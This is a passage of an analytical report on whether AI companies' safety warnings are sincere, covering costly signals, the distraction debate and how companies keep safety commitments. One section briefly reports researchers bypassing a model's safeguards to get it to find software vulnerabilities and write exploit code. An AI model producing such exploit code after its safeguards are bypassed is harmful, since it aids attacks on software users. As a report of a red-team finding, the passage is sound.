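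Alexander goes too far, though, when he calls all the cynical stories "clearly false", because a sincere belief can still be useful to the person who holds it. Amodei may have feared AI in 2013 and still have decided in 2026 to emphasize the danger in a way that helped Anthropic, or to prefer the remedies that suited the company best. His early statements are evidence about where the fear came from, but only weak evidence about how the company uses it.

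People within a company can also have different priorities. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of a 2017 presentation at OpenAI by Page Hedley, the policy and ethics adviser Amodei had hired, on how a coalition of AI labs might avert a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. If that recollection is accurate, it makes little sense to ask whether OpenAI as a whole was sincere in 2017, because the answer differed from person to person.

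Sincere fear of catastrophe does less to explain silence about rights. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has good reason to write about that first and at greatest length, but not to leave out discrimination, since a paragraph about it would hardly weaken the main warning. The same belief is also a reason to write more about governance, because who controls AI matters more as it becomes more powerful. In his June essay, Amodei both warned of catastrophe and proposed limits on state surveillance, so the two concerns can coexist. When a company doesn't mention rights at all, there must be another reason for at least part of the omission, such as its writers' training, the type of document or a wish to avoid the subject.

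Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the focus on existential risk lowers the priority of existing dangers, including military AI that helps kill people. Even if she is right, that would not show that warnings about existential risk are insincere.

### Different readers and legal exposure

The last explanation does not depend on what anyone at the company believes about catastrophe:

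1. Companies write for different readers, and avoid statements that could help someone sue them.
2. An admission that a product has discriminated against people or violated their privacy could help an existing plaintiff.
3. A warning about a future catastrophe is less risky, because nobody has suffered it yet.
4. Therefore, companies will often write more freely about future catastrophes than about present violations of rights.

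In the corporate documents that Saeri and colleagues studied, far more developers acknowledged discrimination than misalignment, which is an obvious counterexample to this view. A company can be led to discuss discrimination by its duty to inform investors, or to avoid the subject by fear of lawsuits. Supporters of the view need to predict the balance for each kind of document before counting, because otherwise they could explain any result after the fact.

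Audience may also explain changes in emphasis over time. *Anthropic CEO长期警告AI风险换来出口管制 杨立昆：自食其果* (凤凰网科技, 2026) relays a Business Insider report that Amodei had softened his statements about job losses in the weeks before mid-June, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, while continuing to warn just as strongly about other risks. The marketing explanation fits this poorly, because some employers would like to buy AI that can replace half of entry-level office workers. The change fits better with Anthropic having begun to worry about how investors, workers and politicians will react. But the timing alone doesn't prove this, since Amodei may have changed his mind about jobs.

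### Several explanations can be true at once

Suppose a chief executive truly fears catastrophe and writes an essay about it. A policy adviser adds a request for rules that resemble what the company already does, and a lawyer removes a sentence about biased hiring. The marketing team then publishes the essay in the week of a product launch. All five explanations apply to this essay without anyone having to lie.

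The leader of an American think tank, interviewed by Wei and colleagues, said that some people in industry may genuinely support regulation, but that their positions can "be accidentally or purposely co-opted" by people with more selfish goals.

A leader can be sincere in making statements that also benefit the company, so evidence for either is not evidence against the other. To find out how much each explanation contributes, researchers need observations that would be more likely under one than under the others.

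| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational cover | The company drops a safeguard but keeps advertising it | The company pays for safeguards that it never publicizes |
| Influence over regulation | Its lobbyists privately oppose rules it supports in public | It privately supports strict rules that it had no part in writing |
| Marketing by danger | Its warnings cluster around product launches and share sales | It continues to issue warnings that lose it customers |
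| Sincere belief | Its leaders express the same fears in private | Its leaders dismiss the danger in private |
| Readers and legal exposure | The same person writes differently for different readers | The balance is the same in every kind of document |

Most of these observations concern private conversations or conduct, which is why collecting more public statements adds so little.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

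Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and does not bind the speaker. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. Drivers believe each other's turn signals, for example, because nobody wants a crash. A company's warning is less reliable because the company may benefit if people believe it, whether or not it is true.

A costly signal is an act that is informative because an insincere actor would lose too much by copying it. A sincere company must therefore be much more willing to do it than a cynical one. A television advertisement about safety may cost millions, but it doesn't meet this condition if a cynical company would pay no more for it than a sincere one and may expect the same return.

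Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, makes this more precise. Divide companies into sincere ones, which would act on their fears even at a high price, and strategic ones, which would not. This is a simplification, because real companies have mixed motives. The probability that a company is sincere after it performs some act is:

P(sincere | act) = (*p* × *s*) ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *t*)

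Here *p* is the probability of sincerity before the act, *s* is the share of sincere companies that would perform it, and *t* is the share of strategic companies that would. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured these shares.

A reader who starts at even odds sets *p*, the probability that a company is sincere, at 50%. If 90% of sincere companies and 70% of strategic ones would issue a warning, a warning raises that probability to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.35), or 56%. If 50% of sincere companies and 10% of strategic ones would take some expensive precaution, taking it raises the probability to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.05), or 83%. The table also shows the results for a more skeptical reader who starts at 20%.

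| What the company does | Sincere companies that would | Strategic companies that would | Result from 50% | Result from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 90% | 70% | 56% | 24% |
| Takes the precaution | 50% | 10% | 83% | 56% |
| Does not take it | 50% | 90% | 36% | 12% |

A warning barely changes the skeptic's estimate of the probability that a company is sincere, but seeing the company take the precaution raises it to slightly above 50%. Not taking the precaution is weaker evidence, because half of the sincere companies would not take it either.

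Repeating a warning adds little evidence that a company is sincere, because a strategic company that found one warning useful will probably issue the next nine as well. If each warning were independent evidence, ten of them would raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to more than 92%. The Financial Times found that Anthropic wrote about risk and regulation about eight times as often as OpenAI, but this makes Anthropic nowhere near eight times as likely to be sincere.

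Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better candidate for a costly signal, and it concerned rights as well as safety. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (Dey, Dastin and Thomas, 2026) reports that the supply-chain designation followed Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On March 26, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the dispute, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. In October, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael, a Pentagon official, still ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

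Anthropic could expect to lose military business by refusing, even if it did not expect the designation. The refusal may have earned it goodwill among employees and customers who dislike surveillance, so the net effect on the company is uncertain. Still, a company that cared only about revenue would have been more likely to accept the contract terms. The refusal shows that a company that speaks publicly mostly in terms of safety may still defend rights in its contracts.

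### The June 2026 access restriction

In June 2026, the US government abruptly restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models, and critics blamed the company's own warnings. If the warnings did lead to the restriction, they turned out to be very expensive, but there are several problems with treating that expense as proof that Anthropic meant them.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for general use, and only a few trusted partners had access to Mythos. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

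On June 12, after learning of the Amazon report, the government imposed export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered all foreign nationals, including U.S. residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

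The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. In its statement, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said other public models could find the same weaknesses. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust.

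On June 26, the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and more staff and computing power for joint testing. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as essentially the same situation as before the government intervened.

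According to 凤凰网科技, LeCun said that Amodei had spread absurd alarm about these models and was reaping what he had sown. But LeCun did not support the restriction. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he compared it to banning the printing press.

The warnings may not have caused the restriction. The official quoted by Lawrence complained about Anthropic's handling of a flaw, not about Amodei's essays. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, even though OpenAI had warned about risk much less often that year. That suggests officials were reacting to what the models could do. Amodei's warnings may still have contributed by making officials more likely to treat a small flaw as an emergency.

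The restriction hurt Anthropic, but it lasted only 18 days. Axios noted that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models, so a permanent restriction could have been disastrous for a company about to sell shares. Anthropic afterward had a closer relationship with the government and a leading role in drafting an industry standard for judging how serious such flaws are.

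Even if the warnings had caused a large loss, that loss would be weak evidence of sincerity unless Anthropic had expected it when issuing them. Someone who parks in what looks like a legal space and then gets a ticket has not shown a willingness to pay for parking. Likewise, a loss can distinguish sincere companies from strategic ones only if they consider it when deciding what to do.

Anthropic had little reason to expect this restriction. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) pointed out that an executive order from earlier that month gave the government no mechanism to stop a model's release. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, called the restriction a reversal of American policy. Its legal basis was also doubtful, since Lawfare considered it far from clear that using a model remotely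 counts as an export.

In the illustrative calculation, a loss that nobody foresees doesn't change the share of companies that would issue the warning, which stays at 90% for sincere companies and 70% for strategic ones. The probability of sincerity therefore stays at 56%, however much the company later loses. If companies had foreseen a small risk of a restriction, perhaps only 65% of strategic companies would have issued the warning, and the probability would be 58%. Some risk was foreseeable in June, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon and Amodei had been asking for the government to have the power to block models.

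Anthropic's response to the order is somewhat better evidence, because by then it knew how much such an order would hurt it. In its statement that day, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, a position that a strategic company might have dropped as soon as it lost its best product. However, Anthropic asked for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said that the June order did not meet this standard, so the law it wanted would have protected it from orders like this one. Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A very cautious company might have agreed, but so might a strategic company that wanted to please the government, and a sincere one could have refused because it thought the flaw was trivial.

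By the time Amodei called for a slowdown in September, it was widely known that the government was willing to use export controls against an AI company. In October, Michael said openly that such controls could keep the labs in line. If executives believed that alarming essays made another restriction more likely, they took more risk with their later warnings than with their earlier ones, which makes the later warnings a better sign of sincerity. If they concluded that officials had reacted only to the flaw in Fable, they would have seen about as little risk in the later essays as in the earlier ones.

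## Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

An executive can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still do harm by talking about it. Many critics say that warnings of human extinction distract people from discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. Their argument has four steps:

1. The public, journalists and politicians can pay attention to only a limited number of problems.
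2. Companies' warnings move some of that attention toward catastrophe.
3. Attention to present harms therefore falls.
4. Policy on those harms becomes weaker as a result.

### Who makes the argument

The argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms became popular in mid-2023, soon after several AI chief executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in a reply called *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the warnings a diversion by people who were also investing heavily in AI companies. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards and colleagues, argued that a few prominent warnings could redirect a whole debate because institutions, like people, have finite attention, and people take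 cues from one another about where to direct it.

The argument returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's warnings received wide news coverage. Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) made the same complaint a few days later.

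Some supporters of the argument work in the industry. Nick Clegg, while president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and was skeptical of futuristic predictions. The argument could be as useful to a company that wants to avoid rules on its most powerful models as alarm about catastrophe is to another company.

### Testing the causal steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assessed four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk: more investment in AI, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion toward the future, and politicians legislating for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each, they asked whether it happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called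 for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023 and so has a stake in the answer.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth than fear of AI, since it could have increased both the investment and the fear. Executives also had influence long before anyone worried about AI. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their own industries, and they usually played down the dangers.

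Swoboda and colleagues found only limited evidence of the third effect, that companies consistently steered discussion toward the future. They pointed out that Google's chief executive had called biased and inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and taken the feature offline. Their assessment dates from January 2025 and fits Anthropic less well after Amodei's 2026 essays. Step 2 of the argument combines two claims, that companies talk about catastrophe and that their talk changes what everyone else pays attention to. The first is true of some companies in some kinds of document, but counting the companies' own words cannot establish the second.

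The evidence on politicians is mixed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians had not neglected present problems, but it is a weaker sign than it looks, because legislators had already spent a good deal of time on SB 1047 before the veto.

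They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, noting that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and that funders still supported organizations in the field. Critics can reply that interest in almost everything related to AI grew after ChatGPT, and that interest in present harms might have grown faster without the warnings. To answer that reply, researchers need to compare people who have heard the warnings with similar people who have not.

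### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, made this comparison in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

One group read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate risks, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

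The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings, in points on each scale. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upward because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
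|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
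| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If existential headlines distracted people from immediate risks, their effects on concern about those risks should be negative. Six of the seven effects are positive, although only one of those six is clearly distinguishable from zero. In Study 3, participants also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

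The exception is the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. Study 3 did not reproduce this fall. Its unadjusted p-value (0.45) implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 would probably have shown up. But each participant in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, while each participant in Study 3 rated all of them. The samples also differed, as half of the Study 2 participants were British. It isn't clear which result is closer to the truth.

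The title of the article is therefore a little too strong. Hoes and Gilardi repeat its claim in their introduction and discussion, but they report their results more cautiously, saying they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. No independent team appears to have replicated the experiments. The experiments tested the effect of reading five headlines once, whereas a company's warnings may reach the same people for years.

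### Why institutions may behave differently

Participants in these experiments could rate every risk as high, but institutions have to divide limited time and money among subjects. A committee may have only ten hearing days, an editor may have only one AI reporter, and a foundation may have a fixed budget. An institution may therefore spend less time on discrimination even if no individual becomes less worried about it.

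Whether it does depends on two quantities:

attention to present harms = total attention to AI × (1 − catastrophe's share)

Suppose a legislature holds 10 hearings on AI in a year, one of them on catastrophe. After a series of alarming essays, catastrophe takes up 40% of the hearings. If there are still 10 in total, the number on present harms falls from 9 to 6. If the alarm persuades legislators to hold 15, the number on present harms stays at 9, and if they hold 20, it rises to 12. Critics who point to catastrophe's growing share must also show that the total hasn't grown enough to make up for it.

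The evidence from research is similarly ambiguous. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025 at the conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, but this could have happened without any decline in ethics research. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that scrutinizes automated decisions, says that narratives about long-term risk receive "outsized resources". Even if that is true, it amounts to distraction only if work on present harms lost money it would otherwise have received.

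*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still calls the question contested. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of catastrophe diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

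The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used to argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he also distinguished individual opinion from the coalitions that lobby for policy, and said he had been wrong about both. He thought the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order, despite their reluctance to work together.

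### News coverage and public opinion

News coverage up to late 2024 gives little support to the idea that talk of catastrophe had crowded out other AI risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to identify the negative impacts of AI in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries. Societal risks, such as job losses and election manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal risks and risks to rights appeared in 32.9%. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%, compared with 13.0% for discrimination and bias alone.

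These shares are approximate. In a test sample, GPT-4o put about 15% of the impacts into a clearly wrong category, and the team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles it had selected, partly because of paywalls. Allaham and colleagues also combined almost three years of coverage, which is a more serious limitation for the distraction argument because existential risk could have displaced other stories in the weeks after a famous warning even if its overall share was small. The articles also end in October 2024, long before the executives' calls for a slowdown.

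Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Yet 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed since March. That share might have fallen if September's warnings had distracted people from present harms.

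Other worries grew along with the fear of extinction. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. YouGov found more concern about extinction than in March 2025 and slightly more about several particular harms, although fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. These polls can't isolate the effect of company warnings, since AI itself was changing over the same period.

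Fear of extinction is also a poor measure of political attention. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. This is a problem for step 2, because the warnings may have changed what many voters believe without changing what they want politicians to work on. The survey also suggests that algorithmic discrimination competes for attention less with extinction than with issues unrelated to AI.

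### What state legislators worked on

American state legislatures provide a more direct test. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, sorted 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private companies. Frontier models accounted for 2.9% and AI safety for 5.4%, compared with 11.7% for high-risk automated decisions, 9.6% for employment and 8.8% for health. Their collection leaves out election bills and changes to criminal law, which include many bills on deepfakes, so it probably understates legislators' attention to present harms.

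Bills on catastrophic risk spread in 2026, but few became law. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah among the states that introduced them. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Illinois became the third state to adopt safety rules for frontier models, after California and New York. Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 new state AI laws by July 1. Fourteen regulated companion chatbots, mostly by requiring warnings and protections against self-harm and sexual content involving minors, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI.

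One fact does fit the distraction argument. Policy on a present harm weakened while companies were warning about catastrophe, as step 4 predicts. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, when Colorado greatly narrowed the law it had passed two years earlier.

Other causes explain legislators' shift away from AI discrimination better than talk of catastrophe does. Gluck and colleagues report that industry and free-market advocates had opposed broad laws like Colorado's, arguing that they would stifle innovation and hurt American competitiveness. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge burdensome state AI laws and told officials to explore withholding broadband funds from states that passed them. Under the order, states could still regulate some subjects, including child safety and data centers,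 and they then legislated heavily on both. Much of the legislative activity went to these other present harms. If talk of catastrophe had drawn legislators' attention away from discrimination, one would expect many new laws on frontier models instead.

Federal pressure hasn't been proven to be a cause either. Babwah Brennen found no simple relationship between a state's broadband funding and whether it had passed AI laws. The number of laws also doesn't measure how much time legislators spent on an issue, since one contested bill on frontier models could take more work than several on chatbots.

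### Whether alarm helps regulation in general

Warnings about catastrophe might also help with present harms, by persuading people that AI needs regulating at all. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, reading about existential risks led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. Biden's executive order, which came after the 2023 extinction statement, covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as safety. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development.

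None of this shows that the warnings caused the support. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. That period included the first wave of extinction warnings and the public's first months with ChatGPT. The figure was again 52% in June 2026, so three more years of warnings had added little to general concern.

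Fear of AI may not be enough by itself to make people want more regulation, either. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers about EU rules, found that support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether people thought existing regulation went far enough. A voter who fears AI but believes the government has it under control may not ask for new rules.

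Campaigns about present harms and campaigns about extinction can also hurt each other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that AI ethics campaigns had damaged the case for preventing extinction, because the Trump administration had come to hate the word "safety" by associating it with them. This is one commentator's impression, but it suggests that support for one kind of AI regulation doesn't automatically carry over to another.

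Even when alarm about catastrophe leads to a law, the law may not cover the harms critics have in mind. IAPP notes that the catastrophic-risk rules in California and New York concern outcomes such as more than fifty deaths or over a billion dollars in damage from a single incident, so they do not cover harms such as losing a job offer to a biased hiring program.

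## Whether the companies act as they speak

Counting how often a company writes about safety doesn't measure how thoroughly it tests its models. A fair comparison of words and conduct requires a dated statement, a commitment specific enough to check, and a later action that somebody observed.

Some promises are specific enough to check. In July 2023, for example, seven companies promised the White House that they would use bounties or prizes to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their AI systems. Anyone can look up whether a company runs such a program and whether it covers AI. OpenAI's claim that its primary duty is to humanity can't be checked this way, because people would disagree about which acts violate that duty. The date of a statement also matters, because companies revise their policies. If a 2024 release conflicts with a 2026 policy, that shows a change of policy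 rather than a broken promise.

### Promises to the White House

By July 2024, 16 companies had made the same eight voluntary commitments, on subjects such as testing, security and research into bias. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether the companies had kept them. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The promise to study societal risks became four indicators, one of which was whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, citing a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements. The team used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

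OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. The average was 53.3%. Apple met four, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, compared with more than 15 months for the others.

The companies did worst at showing that they protect model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators, which limits the average to 10 of 48, or 20.8%. The best average, 92.2%, was for labeling AI-generated sound and images. Half of the companies made no models that produce either, so they could get full marks without labeling anything.

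The scores on individual indicators are more informative than the totals. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. But neither showed that its trust and safety team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection were the only companies that did.

The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the combinations, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. If each scorer awarded points at about the rate seen in the final scores, they would have agreed on about half by chance, and kappa would be about 0.51. Vague promises caused much of the disagreement, because it is hard to say what a company must do to count as "advancing privacy" or "protecting children". Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child protection groups, even though encryption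 on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate document, which does not prove that the company did nothing. A company may also have good reason to stay silent, since a detailed account of its defenses could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that make public promises and praise transparency should expect people to judge them on what they disclose.

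Counting only the promises that a company has published evidence of keeping is a reasonable standard of accountability, but it can distort comparisons of words with conduct. Suppose two companies each keep 20 of their 30 promises. One publishes evidence for 18 and the other for 10, so they score 60% and 33%. The first has probably also published more pages about safety, and therefore used safety words more often. A researcher comparing word counts with scores would then conclude that the company that talks more about safety behaves better, although both kept the same number of promises.

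### What four chatbot makers wrote

*Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?*, by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson, compares principles with practice at the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. According to George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025), only OpenAI and Google mentioned "responsible AI" or something similar on their websites. None of the four companies explained on its website how the idea shaped its chatbot or who was accountable for harm. In technical documents from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, responsible AI concepts made up 0.004% of the words.

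The finding on accountability matches De and colleagues' close reading of OpenAI and Google. The word count shows that technical documents seldom use the language of principles, but it is weak evidence of how the companies act, because a technical report can describe dozens of tests for dangerous behavior without calling any of them "responsible AI."

Moreno and Aaronson also questioned the chatbots about fairness, inclusivity and democratic values, and got vague or evasive answers. The university says this suggests that the companies didn't train their chatbots on these principles. But a chatbot's answers are poor evidence of how it was trained, and a company might train one to be cautious about contested political ideas.

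### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) uses a wider range of evidence: company documents, benchmark results, outside research, news reports and a survey answered by five of the nine companies it covers. It has 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies in the domains they knew about and decided for themselves which indicators mattered most.

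Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 points, on a scale where an A is 4). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. Anthropic led in five of the six domains. In existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed people, no company scored above a D+.

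Some of the indicators measure speech. The information-sharing domain, for example, rewards companies whose leaders publicly acknowledge extreme risks. Anthropic's executives do this often, so its first place could partly reflect what they say. As a rough test, converting the published letter grades to points and averaging the other five domains gives Anthropic 2.4, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8 and Meta 1.0, which leaves the order of these four unchanged.

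The current harms domain, which includes benchmark performance, safeguards, incidents and military use, is the closest to real outcomes. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C− there, although neither had published a safety framework. Meta, which had published one, got a D−. The Future of Life Institute says the two Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. If so, regulation can lead a company to adopt some safety practices even if it says little about safety.

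Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said in the release that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". A reviewer who expects people to lose control of AI will give low marks for existential safety to any company that keeps building it, so the failing grades depend heavily on the reviewers' views about risk.

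The ranking depends less on those views, because the same reviewers judged all the companies. Mistral had a different objection. It told Axios that the index penalizes developers who release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair complaint about tests of a model's default behavior, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework.

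### Pledges to pause

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause by themselves if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, Anthropic reasoned that a company that kept such commitments when others did not would fall behind and do little to reduce overall risk. The newsletter argues in response that weaker commitments speed up development everywhere, which gives companies a reason to weaken them further.

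Both could be right. If one company pauses and five others continue, the world may be hardly any safer, and the most careful company will have lost its influence. But this was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge. By 2026, the models were more capable and far more money was at stake, so a pause had become both more likely and more expensive. If a company withdraws a pledge as keeping it becomes expensive, the pledge was not much of a costly signal.

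Dropping a pledge is still different from breaking it. To show that Anthropic broke its promise, a critic would have to find an occasion when the old policy required a pause and Anthropic carried on. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute instead criticizes the policy itself for focusing too much on future catastrophes from the start and neglecting harm from existing chatbots. For Khlaaf, the revision removed only a "veneer of safety". On that view, even a company that kept every promise in the policy would not have addressed most present harms.

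In September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Anthropic defended its record by citing the same policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes it as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone, but a policy can still set out when to slow down if others do too. An accurate defense would have mentioned that condition.

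The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. While that power exists, OpenAI can follow its own framework and still release a model that its advisers opposed, so such a release would not prove that the company had broken a commitment.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found similar loopholes across the industry. It scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best commitments from all 12 would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have promised considerably more by adopting commitments others had already made. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including pausing, and seven scored zero on involving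 internal auditors. Some frameworks had also become weaker between versions without a clear justification. The scores cover only the written frameworks, so a company could do better or worse in practice.

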